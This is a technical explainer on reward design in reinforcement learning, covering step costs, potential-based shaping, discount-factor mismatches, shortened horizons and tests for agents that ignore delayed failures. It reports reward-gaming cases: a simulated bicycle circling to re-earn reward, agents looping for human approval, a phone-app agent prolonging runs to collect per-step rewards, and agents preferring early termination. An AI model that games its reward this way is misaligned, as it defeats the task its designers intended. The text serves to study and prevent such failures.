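Designers often give the agent a small negative reward at every step so that it finishes its task quickly. If the process never ended, this would lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. But a failure ends the negative rewards, as it did for the pump scored by its running costs. A safe pump receives −1 per step forever, a discounted total of −100 at γ = 0.99, so the break-even penalty rises by 100 however long the failure is delayed.

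This makes step costs dangerous even when failures happen fast and discounting does little harm. With a step cost of 1, running slowly forever has a return of −20, so a controller that could break the pump in a single fast step would do so unless the penalty were larger than about 20.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves the general result for an idealised agent that chooses optimally. The theory counts everything after the agent's existence ends as zero, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. An agent whose rewards are all negative therefore takes an action that is certain to end its existence if one is available.

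*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term *termination bias* for the tendency to end an episode early, and notes that it can be useful when the agent is supposed to finish quickly. It can also hide a fault in the training method. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this bias, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A training method biased towards ending early does well in the second version and badly in the first.

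The effect is large in practice. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) trained controllers to balance a simulated double pendulum. He shifted the rewards by a constant to make them all positive or all negative, and set the value of everything after the end of an episode to zero, as is standard. With positive rewards, twelve trained controllers averaged about 5,501. With negative rewards, the average was 36 and the scores hardly varied. When he deliberately set the value after the end too low instead, the average with negative rewards rose to about 6,020.

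If the designer needs a per-step penalty of c, a simple correction is to add c/(1−γ) to the failure penalty. For c = 1, this adds 1,000 at γ = 0.999 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Dense rewards that leave the penalty unchanged

A designer can reward the agent at every step without changing the break-even penalty, as long as the rewards have a particular form. Frequent rewards alone therefore do not cause the problem in these examples.

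That form came out of a well-known failure. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but did not punish it for moving away. The rider rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward again on each lap. The remedy is to take back the reward whenever the rider loses the ground it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell worked this out as a theorem in 1999.

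The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over the first T steps of a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

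The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, after multiplication by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by this same amount, and when outcomes are random, the same holds for the expected return. The best policy stays the best, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the whole ranking of policies by return stays the same.

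Suppose the designer gives the pump a potential of 100 while it runs fast and 0 when it runs slow or has broken. The controller earns 99 on its first fast step, which looks like a strong incentive to run fast. It then loses 1 on every further fast step and 100 on the step into the breakdown. The discounted sum of these gains and losses is exactly zero, so the break-even penalty for a 500-step delay is still 2,944.

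Density alone therefore does not make an agent short-sighted. The theorem also means that shaping of this kind can't cure short-sightedness. If a penalty of 1,000 was too small before shaping, it is still too small afterwards, because shaping doesn't change the ranking that put the dangerous course first.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that receives this shaping updates its estimates in the same way as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates include the potential. If the potential does not reflect the hazard, those initial estimates don't either, and the agent still has to learn about the hazard from the penalty. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that the proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and that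 the equivalence may not carry over to neural networks.

The theorem compares complete returns, so an agent with a shorter lookahead may count the 99 and miss some of the later deductions. The theorem also describes the best policy, not how training proceeds. Designers still find new uses for the idea. *PGPO* (2026), for example, uses differences of potential to assign credit in language-model agents.

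### Potentials that are not zero at the end

The proof relies on γᵀΦ(s_T) disappearing. When a run ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on how and when the run ended. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above about 0.1.

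When a failure is delayed, the penalty and the leftover potential are discounted equally because they arrive at the same moment, so the potential of the failure state cancels an equal amount of the penalty. For example, if the potential is the amount of water in a reservoir, and the reservoir holds 500 units when the pump breaks after 500 steps, the break-even penalty rises by 500, from 2,944 to 3,444.

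Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward, as a step cost does, is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ−1). A cost of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a potential of 100 in every state, including the broken one. This is why the pump's required penalty rose by exactly 100.

Grześ shows that the designer can restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including where the training program cuts it off at a time limit. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not work, because the agent's return then still includes the potential of the state before that step.

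### Terms of another form

Most hand-made bonuses are not differences of potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which Bahrpeyma explains as meaning that no other form is safe in *every* possible environment. People sometimes read this as a ban on every other form, but a different term may be harmless in a particular environment. The designer has to check it there, for example by recalculating the break-even penalty.

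This applies to rewards that language models write. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a model write reward programs for agents in small grid worlds, then revise them after short test runs. On a task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. They stress that these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs.

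A bonus received only once can't build up like this, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which course the agent prefers. On the pump, a single bonus of 1 for the first fast step raises the penalty required for a 500-step delay by 152, because the bonus counts in full while the penalty is discounted to 0.66% of its value.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to convert other bonuses into a safe form. The methods apply to tasks that end, with bonuses that do not depend on the agent's later actions. The agent receives each bonus as usual, but the methods subtract it again before the end of the run. In two small grid worlds, this prevented agents from settling on inferior policies.

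A later deduction that cancels a bonus has to be larger than the bonus to make up for the discount. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.5 after 500 steps takes a deduction of 76. The required deduction grows exponentially with the delay, at the same rate as a late penalty, so a designer who uses such a conversion for a slow hazard should schedule the deductions early.

Some potentials change during training, for instance because the program learns them. Bahrpeyma reports that the guarantee can still hold if each reward uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the agent reached it. Many training programs store past steps and reuse them. If the program later updates the new state's potential but not the old state's, the terms no longer cancel.

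### A mismatched discount

A more subtle error is to leave γ out of the shaping term and reward the plain difference, F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This looks more natural, since the agent gains when the potential rises, loses when it falls and receives nothing when it stays the same. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (1−γ)Φ(s′).

The first part is correct shaping, which adds up to −Φ(s₀) over an endless run. The discounted sum of the plain differences is therefore

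−Φ(s₀) + (1−γ) Σ γᵗΦ(s_{t+1}).

The second term is an ordinary reward for being in states with a high potential. At γ = 0.99, it is equivalent to a reward of 1 per step for staying in a state with Φ = 100. The agent does not receive this as an explicit positive reward, because it comes from the plain difference leaving out the 1 per step that correct shaping would subtract.

The pump with a potential of 100 for running fast shows what this does to the penalty.

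| Shaping term | First fast step | Each further fast step | Step into the breakdown | Discounted sum (N = 500) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | +99 | −1 | −100 | 0 | 2,944 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | +100 | 0 | −100 | +99.3 | about 18,100 |

The plain differences would cancel without discounting, but with it the controller gains 100 at the start and loses it so late that the loss hardly counts. The required penalty rises about sixfold, as it would if the designer had added 1 to the reward for every fast step. Grześ confirms that the plain difference is not guaranteed to be harmless when γ is below 1, because its effect depends on how the environment behaves.

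Engineers sometimes leave out γ deliberately because, with correct shaping, a small improvement can earn a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko show that for positive potentials this happens whenever the improvement is smaller than (1−γ)/γ times the current potential. At γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 100 to one of 101 receives 99.99 − 100 = −0.01. Early in training, such rewards can steer the agent away from useful actions.

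In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) met this problem when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used γ = 0.99 for training but γ = 1 in the shaping term. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee, but report that training became much faster and more stable.

In their case the mismatch probably did little harm. Their potentials scored the robot's posture, height and leg position and added up to at most 6, so the hidden reward was at most 0.06 per step, while the robot could earn up to 15 per step for following the commanded speed and turning rate. They compared this shaping with the more common practice of adding the same scores directly to the reward at every step. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, but its results depended much less on how heavily they weighted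 each term.

The same error can appear when a designer lengthens the agent's horizon and forgets to update the shaping term. If the shaping term uses a discount g and the agent uses γ, the mismatch adds a hidden reward of (g−γ)Φ(s′) at every step. Raising the agent's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 while g stays at 0.99 subtracts 0.9 from the reward per step in a state with a potential of 100. If that state is safe, the agent is penalized for staying in it, which makes failure more attractive.

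To check existing settings, a designer can multiply each state's potential by g−γ, add the result to the ordinary reward for entering that state, and recalculate the break-even penalty.

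## Checking how far ahead the agent still looks

Engineers often say that shaping "shortens the horizon", which can mean three different things. A shaped reward can let the agent identify the best action by looking fewer steps ahead. A designer can, for that reason, train the agent with less lookahead. And a learning algorithm can learn about frequent rewards before rare ones, even when its lookahead covers both.

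An agent that looks only a short way ahead is dangerous when a failure lies further off, because a larger penalty for that failure may not change what the agent chooses. A reward that needs little lookahead is harmless in itself.

### How much lookahead a reward needs

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define the *reward horizon* as the number of steps of lookahead that suffices to pick the best action. We can check whether a task has a reward horizon of H by solving it from each state the best policy visits, as if it ended after H steps. The first action of each short solution must also be the best first action in the full task, up to a small chance of error. They also require the random variation in returns to be small enough, compared with the gap between the best policy and its competitors, for a learner to tell the policies apart.

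A pump that breaks 200 steps after its first fast step, with a penalty above the break-even value of 49, has a reward horizon of 201 steps. An agent that looks fewer steps ahead leaves the breakdown out of its calculation, so running fast looks better. The pump earns a reward at every step, which shows that frequent rewards do not guarantee a short reward horizon.

A long reward horizon makes learning slow. Laud and DeJong prove their results for a simple algorithm that tries every policy within the horizon. With two actions and no randomness, a horizon of H steps has 2ᴴ possible action sequences, which is 1,024 for a horizon of 10 and more than 10⁶⁰ for a horizon of 201.

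They also tested a standard learning algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per run. They used a shaping reward that already worked well and gave the walker its average at different intervals. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 runs with shaping after every action, 2,700 with shaping every 5 actions, 4,500 with shaping every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. Prompt feedback clearly helped, but the shaping reward was accurate to begin with.

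Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measure the same property with a discount factor instead of a number of steps. They lower the discount factor until the policy the designer wants is no longer the best. The *subjective discount* is the lowest value reached before this happens. A low subjective discount means even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly.

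In the main example, the agent has to walk from one end of a chain of 60 states to the other, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Reward | Subjective discount | Equivalent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, −1 everywhere else | 0.92 | 13 steps |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.95 | 20 steps |
| Subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.82 | 5.7 steps |
| A designed reward for every state | 0.21 | 1.3 steps |

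Adding the constant subgoal rewards increased the lookahead needed, and the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. The graded subgoal rewards reduced the lookahead needed and sped up learning considerably. Sowerby and colleagues also tried another reward that covered every state but gave the best action almost the same value as the next best, and the agent learned much worse with it. They calculated the good rewards with an optimisation program that needs a full description of the environment and the correct policy. To do this for a slow hazard, a designer would already have to know which actions cause the hazard.

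The subjective discount is also useful for checking existing settings. With a breakdown after 200 steps and a penalty of 1,000, the pump's subjective discount is about 0.976. The controller runs slow if it trains at 0.99, but at 0.97 the same rewards and penalty make running fast the better choice.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) proves that some rewards require no lookahead. Under two conditions, an agent is already optimal if it always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The first, which concerns tasks where the agent has to remember earlier observations, is that any simple machine that reproduces the task's expected returns must also store everything from the past that helps to predict the next observation and reward. The second is that no potential-based correction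 to the immediate reward could improve the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead.

The condition on corrections comes close to assuming the result. One possible correction uses each state's true long-term value as the potential, so that the immediate reward ranks all actions correctly. If even that brings no improvement, the agent's choices were already optimal. The pump's reward fails the condition, because a lower potential for a pump that has run fast would stop a one-step agent from running it fast. The reward is therefore not dense in the theorem's sense, although the agent receives it at every step. The theorem covers only planning, and Malegaonkar and colleagues make no claim about how quickly or reliably an algorithm learns.

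### Training with less lookahead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon deliberately to speed up training. To make up for the missing future, they use a *heuristic* h, which is a guess at the long-term return from each state. An engineer can write it by hand, or a program can estimate it from recorded data. Their method, HuRL, works in rounds:

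1. The agent acts in the original environment, and the program stores each state, action, reward r and next state s′.
2. The program chooses a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1.
3. It replaces each reward with r + (1−λ)γh(s′) and lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains on the altered data.
5. In later rounds the program raises λ towards 1, which removes the heuristic and restores the original discount.

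If outcomes are random, the altered reward is on average r + (1−λ)γE[h(s′)], where E is the expected value over possible next states. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the agent trains with a discount factor of 0.9405, so its horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17.

The extra term is the hidden reward that a mismatched shaping discount produces. Cheng and colleagues prove that HuRL is equivalent, up to a potential-based term, to shaping with γ while the agent trains with λγ. They mismatch the discounts deliberately, which would be a mistake if the agent were supposed to keep its full horizon.

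A chain of ten states, with the agent starting in state 3, illustrates the method. A small reward is close by on the left, while going right begins with a loss. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to go right. Halving the discount factor to 0.45 without a heuristic produces a short-sighted policy that fails to do so.

Cheng and colleagues then compared two heuristics at the halved discount. HuRL found the best policy when the heuristic was the long-term return of an agent that moves at random. When the heuristic was the return of the short-sighted policy, HuRL failed until λ came close to 1. The random agent earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy does, but its returns rise and fall along the chain in the same way as the best policy's. Only the differences between states matter, because adding a constant to the heuristic h changes nothing.

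They also put a limit on the damage from a poor heuristic. If h is wrong by at most ε in any state, ignoring a constant offset, the loss in return due to the heuristic is at most

((1−λγ)/(1−γ))² × ε.

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 this is about 35ε. At λ = 0.5 it is about 2,550ε.

A heuristic is likely to be wrong about slow hazards. Suppose an engineer applies λ = 0.95 to the pump that breaks after 200 steps, with the heuristic h set to 0 everywhere. The break-even penalty rises from 49 to about 716,000. A heuristic equal to the true long-term return would bring the penalty back to 49, but it would have to give lower values to pumps that have run fast. A heuristic estimated from recorded data won't do this if the recordings stop before the pumps break. Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic estimates, which give low values to states that the data cover poorly. These would not help if the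 data contained many pumps that were running fast and had not broken yet.

The method's final step is supposed to restore the long horizon, but tuning can prevent this. On the simulated hopping robot, the best setting kept λ at about 0.95 throughout training, and performance dropped when Cheng and colleagues raised it above 0.98. An engineer who tunes for the fastest progress on such a task may never return to the original discount.

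The same can happen without any heuristic. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for an agent collecting rewards scattered over a grid, a discount factor of 0.938 worked best when the rewards lay close together, and 0.969 when they were more spread out. Those values correspond to horizons of 16 and 32 steps. A penalty 200 steps away keeps 0.18% of its weight at 0.969 and about 0.0003% at 0.938. If the tuning runs contain no slow failures, the engineer will see no reason in their results to avoid the lower value.

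### Why designers discounted human feedback heavily

Some agents learn from a person who watches them and presses a key to reward or punish their actions. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier projects of this kind used unusually low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Their own earlier method used 0, so the agent considered only the feedback it expected for its next action. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its full value.

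Their explanation is that people give more reward than punishment. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including trainers whose agents performed badly. An agent can then often find a loop of actions that earns more approval than disapproval. If reaching the goal ends the task, the approval ends too, so a far-sighted agent prefers to keep looping. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

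Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used models of 19 trainers' feedback to train new agents at different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0, which may have influenced their feedback. In a second study, seven to ten people per discount factor taught agents that already used that discount factor. Success again fell as the discount factor rose.

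Heavy discounting worked because the trainers looked ahead for the agent and could approve of a step towards the goal long before the agent got there. But the trainer has to judge each action, and the agent learns little about the purpose of the task. An agent with γ = 0 avoids a slow hazard only if its trainer recognises the dangerous action and punishes it immediately.

Knox and Stone kept a longer horizon in their grid task by moving the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, instead of ending the task, so that it could continue to earn approval. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. Far-sighted agents also had an advantage when they blocked a familiar path or started the agent somewhere new, because these agents had learned where the goal was and not just which moves the trainer liked.

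*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and receives a reward for each good step. With no discounting (γ = 1), it learned to prolong its runs to collect more of these rewards instead of finishing the task. The designers kept the reward for completing the task undiscounted, so longer routes that succeeded still received credit. Lowering a single discount factor for all rewards would also have stopped the agent from prolonging its runs, but it would have reduced the weight of every late outcome.

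### When the failure lies beyond the lookahead

A larger penalty can make up for a low discount factor, but it doesn't help when the agent adds up rewards over only a fixed number of steps H, because any failure after step H has a weight of zero.

Potential-based shaping can't correct this on its own. Over an endless run its rewards leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but over H steps their discounted sum is

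γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Both courses begin in the same state, so the term −Φ(s₀) cancels when the agent compares them, leaving the potential of the state each course reaches after H steps. A hazard beyond that point affects the choice only if the potential is lower for states that lead to it.

Take the pump with N = 200 and a controller that looks 50 steps ahead. Running fast earns an extra 0.2 per step, which adds up to

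0.2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 7.9

within the controller's view. The breakdown is another 150 steps away. To make the controller run slow, the difference in potential between a safe pump and one that has run fast must satisfy

0.99⁵⁰ × (Φ_safe − Φ_doomed) > 7.9.

Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the potential has to be more than 13.1 lower in the irrecoverable states. If the potential measures only progress towards a production target, nothing makes it lower there, and it may well be higher. In the earlier example, where the potential is 100 for running fast and 0 for running slow, the controller counts an extra 60.5 in favour of running fast.

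A potential equal to the true long-term value gives the right answer. A safe pump is worth 80. After 50 fast steps, a pump with 150 steps left is worth 77.9 minus 0.221 times the penalty. The safe pump is worth over 13.1 more than this exactly when the penalty is above 49, the break-even value for a controller with unlimited lookahead. The designer therefore has to do the long-range calculation correctly when setting the potential, because the agent no longer does it.

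If the lookahead is extended but still stops short of the breakdown, the difference in potential must be larger. At 100 steps, the controller calculates an advantage of 12.7 for running fast, and the difference in potential must be at least 34.6 to offset it. A potential that was just sufficient at 50 steps would no longer protect the pump.

After H steps, most algorithms add a learned estimate of the return from the state they have reached. This estimate is discounted by γᴴ and serves the same purpose as the potential, so it too has to be at least 13.1 lower for a pump that has run fast. If the agent has never experienced a breakdown, it has no basis for such a difference.

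Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, calculate how long H must be to keep the best policy the same as in the endless task. For rewards between 0 and R and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, it is enough that

H > ln(D / (Φ_max + R/(1−γ))) / ln γ,

where D is the difference in return between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1, potentials of up to 100 and a difference of 1, this means at least 528 steps. The smaller the difference, the longer the lookahead has to be.

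Canonaco and colleagues also prove an exception for tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal. Shaping over H steps keeps the correct ranking of all policies that reach the goal within those steps. The pump has no such goal, so the exception does not apply to it. The exception also does not protect against an agent that reaches its goal in time but causes damage that appears later.

### Learning frequent rewards first

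An agent can neglect a late failure even when its return includes the full penalty, because it may learn to pursue frequent rewards long before it has enough evidence about rare ones. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of learning, that progress slows as rewards become sparser.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) tested how delaying a reward affects learning. Agents in a small grid world had to cross two laser beams to reach an exit, and one agent could block a beam to let the others pass. Each agent's first crossing of each beam earned a reward for the whole group. Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed this reward by 0 to 4 steps, using potential-based shaping to keep the best policy the same. Across 30 runs at each delay, the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner.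 The number of rewards was the same at every delay, so frequency can't explain the difference.

Delaying a reward by four steps hardly changes the return at ordinary discount factors, so the result is about the difficulty of linking a reward to the action that earned it. It is a reason to expect more difficulty at 200 steps, but the experiment included no delays that long and no delayed penalties.

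Shaping can also make failure attractive early in training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a strip of lava through a single gap. They used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy according to how much better or worse things went than its value estimates predicted. With their settings, the weight given to these differences is multiplied by about 0.94 for each step into the future, giving a horizon of 17 steps. Later rewards influence an action mainly through the value estimates, which are unreliable at first.

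The shaping potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. It was zero wherever a run ended, including in the lava, as the invariance theorem requires. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned about +0.5 from shaping, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. This difference cancelled out over a whole run, so the lava was never the better choice.

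The agents still died more often with shaping. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53.3% of runs ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping. With a narrower field of view, the figures were 58.2% and 18.7%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the increase, though this comparison was not among their pre-registered tests. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised deaths less, to 28.9% with the wider view, and sped up learning. A designer could also add a constant to make the potential positive before the end of a run, which turns the bonus for dying into a deduction. The last step into the goal then incurs a deduction too, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this only in a task without lava.

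Malegaonkar and colleagues show that frequent rewards can also hold an agent back throughout training. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid and remember it, since every wrong step sent them back to the start. With a reward only for success, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test runs. A frequent reward for progress along the path raised the success rate to between 26% and 75%. An equally frequent reward for returning to familiar squares lowered it to between 2% and 7%, although this reward was too small to change the best policy.

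They also tried a small penalty for each step off the path. The best policy avoids these steps anyway, so it remained the best. But an agent that doesn't know the path has to make mistakes to find it, and the penalty discouraged those mistakes. All the networks learned to stay where they could lose nothing, and none ever succeeded. Adding a reward for exploring new squares brought most of the networks with memory back to about their earlier level or higher. The networks had therefore failed because they explored too little, not because their horizon was short, so raising γ would have been the wrong remedy.

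### Finding the fault in a trained agent

An agent with too little lookahead typically avoids fast failures and accepts slow ones. It may react to a slow failure only when it is too late to prevent it, about the same small number of steps before the failure each time.

The agent's value estimates can show the same limit. With a penalty of 1,000, the true value is about −47 for a pump that will break in 200 steps and 80 for a safe pump. If the agent's estimates for the two are similar until the breakdown is 50 steps away and then diverge sharply, information about the penalty is not reaching the decision that causes it.

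A simple experiment is to multiply the penalty by ten, retrain the agent and measure how much further the penalty can be delayed before the agent stops avoiding it. For long delays, this extra delay equals ln 10 / (−ln γ), where γ is the discount factor that actually governs the agent's choices.

| Shift after a tenfold penalty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 229 steps | The agent discounts at 0.99 |
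| About 38 steps | The agent discounts at about 0.94 |
| None | The lookahead has a fixed limit, or the agent has not learned about the penalty |

If the configuration file lists γ = 0.99 and the shift is only 38 steps, some other part of the training procedure is shortening the horizon.

A more direct test changes only the delay, as Molinghen and Lenaerts did with their rewards. In a simulator, the designer can vary how long the damage takes to cause a failure. The penalty should exceed the break-even value for the longest delay, so that the safe course is best in every version. The training runs also have to last longer than that delay, or the agent never experiences the failure. The designer then trains several agents at each delay and records how often they choose the dangerous course.

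But with a fixed penalty, the advantage of the safe course shrinks as the delay grows. For the pump with a penalty of 3,800, running slow is better by about 2,340 when the breakdown comes after 50 steps, but only by 50 when it comes after 400. An agent might fail at 400 steps simply because the smaller advantage is harder to detect. A second series of tests can rule this out by adjusting the penalty for each delay so that the advantage stays at 50.

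| Steps to breakdown | Penalty | Advantage of running slow |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 50 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 200 | 422 | 50 |
| 400 | 3,800 | 50 |

An agent that correctly maximises its return at γ = 0.99 should run slow in all four versions. If it runs slow at 50 and 100 steps but fast at 200 and 400, it stops taking the breakdown into account at a delay between 100 and 200 steps. Repeating the series without the shaped reward shows whether shaping is responsible. If much longer training extends this limit, the agent was still learning about the penalty. If not, the designer should look for a cut-off in the training procedure, such as a short rollout or a lowered discount factor, or for a lack of exploration.

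## Lengthening the horizon of the whole objective

If tests show that the discount is hiding a slow failure, the most direct remedy is to discount less. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 means the pump needs no penalty for breakdowns delayed by up to 1,608 steps, compared with 160 before. A breakdown after 500 steps, which required a penalty of 2,944, then requires none, because the loss of all later income is enough to make the controller run the pump slowly. But γ applies to every reward, so the agent also has to learn everything else over the longer horizon.

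### Choosing γ from the time to failure

A penalty h steps away has a weight of γʰ, so the weight falls to a chosen value ε after

h = log ε / log γ

steps. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to decide how long a simulation has to run. They measure how much an agent's return drops when random actions replace a few of its own, and they stop counting rewards after h steps. If rewards have the same average at every step, ε is also the share of the return that the simulation leaves out. At γ = 0.99, a simulation of 299 steps leaves out about 5%.

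Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about rewards as a limitation, and a delayed catastrophe badly violates it. A simulation of the pump that stops at 299 steps shows only the extra output from running fast, because the whole penalty arrives at step 500.

To choose γ, the designer replaces h with the longest time to failure, N, and solves for γ:

γ = ε^(1/N).

Here ε is the weight the penalty should keep, so a designer who tolerates a loss of 10% sets ε to 0.9. For the pump with N = 500, this gives the following settings.

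| Weight left after 500 steps (ε) | γ | Discount horizon | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% | 0.99 | 100 steps | 2,944 |
| 5% | 0.9940 | 167 steps | 502 |
| 20% | 0.9968 | 311 steps | 0 |
| 50% | 0.9986 | 722 steps | none needed |
| 90% | 0.99979 | 4,746 steps | none needed |

Keeping half the weight of a failure takes a horizon about 1.4 times the time to failure, and keeping 90% takes about 9.5 times. For the pump, the first modest increase in γ brings most of the benefit, because the controller already runs slow at any weight above 20%. Raising the weight from 20% to 90% requires a horizon 15 times longer. A designer can therefore avoid many of the drawbacks of a very long horizon by combining a moderate γ with a recalculated penalty.

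### What a longer horizon costs in training

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.999 on 15 tasks that never end. The study trained simulated robots with four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO), with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination. The score was the undiscounted average reward per step at the end of training. Agents trained with γ = 0.999 had a longer horizon and therefore an objective closer to the score, so in theory they should have done at least as well as those trained with γ = 0.99.

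In practice, the score fell in 53 of the 60 combinations, though in some by less than 1%. The table shows the changes for two robots that restart after a fall, as a percentage of the agent's advantage over random actions. The reward-centring rows show the same comparison with a correction explained below.

| Robot | Training | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | ordinary | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
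| Humanoid | with reward centring | −3% | −13% | −9% | −7% |
| Two-legged walker | ordinary | −14% | −4% | −16% | −37% |
| Two-legged walker | with reward centring | −5% | +1% | +5% | −2% |

The main exception was a swimming robot task, where two algorithms scored about eight times as high with the longer horizon. Their scores at 0.99 were low, since no algorithm had learned to swim reasonably well in most runs at that setting. All the comparisons used the same number of training steps, so longer training might recover some of the losses.

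A larger γ slows learning, because each sweep removes less of the error in the value estimates, and it makes returns noisier. If each reward contains independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return is about ten times as large at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99, so an agent needs about ten times as many samples for an equally precise average. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) also warn that the variance of the updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1.

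Wan and colleagues emphasise a third problem, the size of the values. In a task that never ends and whose long-run average reward r does not depend on the starting state, every state's value includes the same large amount, r/(1−γ). Only the differences between these values help the agent choose. With an average reward of 0.8, the shared amount is 80 at γ = 0.99 and 800 at γ = 0.999. If one state is better than another by one point, the network has to distinguish 80 from 81 in the first case and 800 from 801 in the second.

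They tested this explanation by adding 100 to every reward. This doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it makes the common amount much larger. The humanoid's scores fell by 46% to 132%, where a fall of more than 100% means the agent did worse than acting at random.

*Reward centring* removes most of the common amount. The program keeps one running estimate of the average reward, R̄, and subtracts it from each reward before updating the value estimates V. The prediction error for a step from state s to state s′ becomes

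δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the program also moves R̄ by a small fraction of δ. With centring, adding 100 to the rewards no longer had a noticeable effect, and the longer horizon did much less harm. It did not remove the harm everywhere. A four-legged robot that never restarted still lost between 10% and 66%, and Wan and colleagues advise designers to keep tuning γ on complex tasks.

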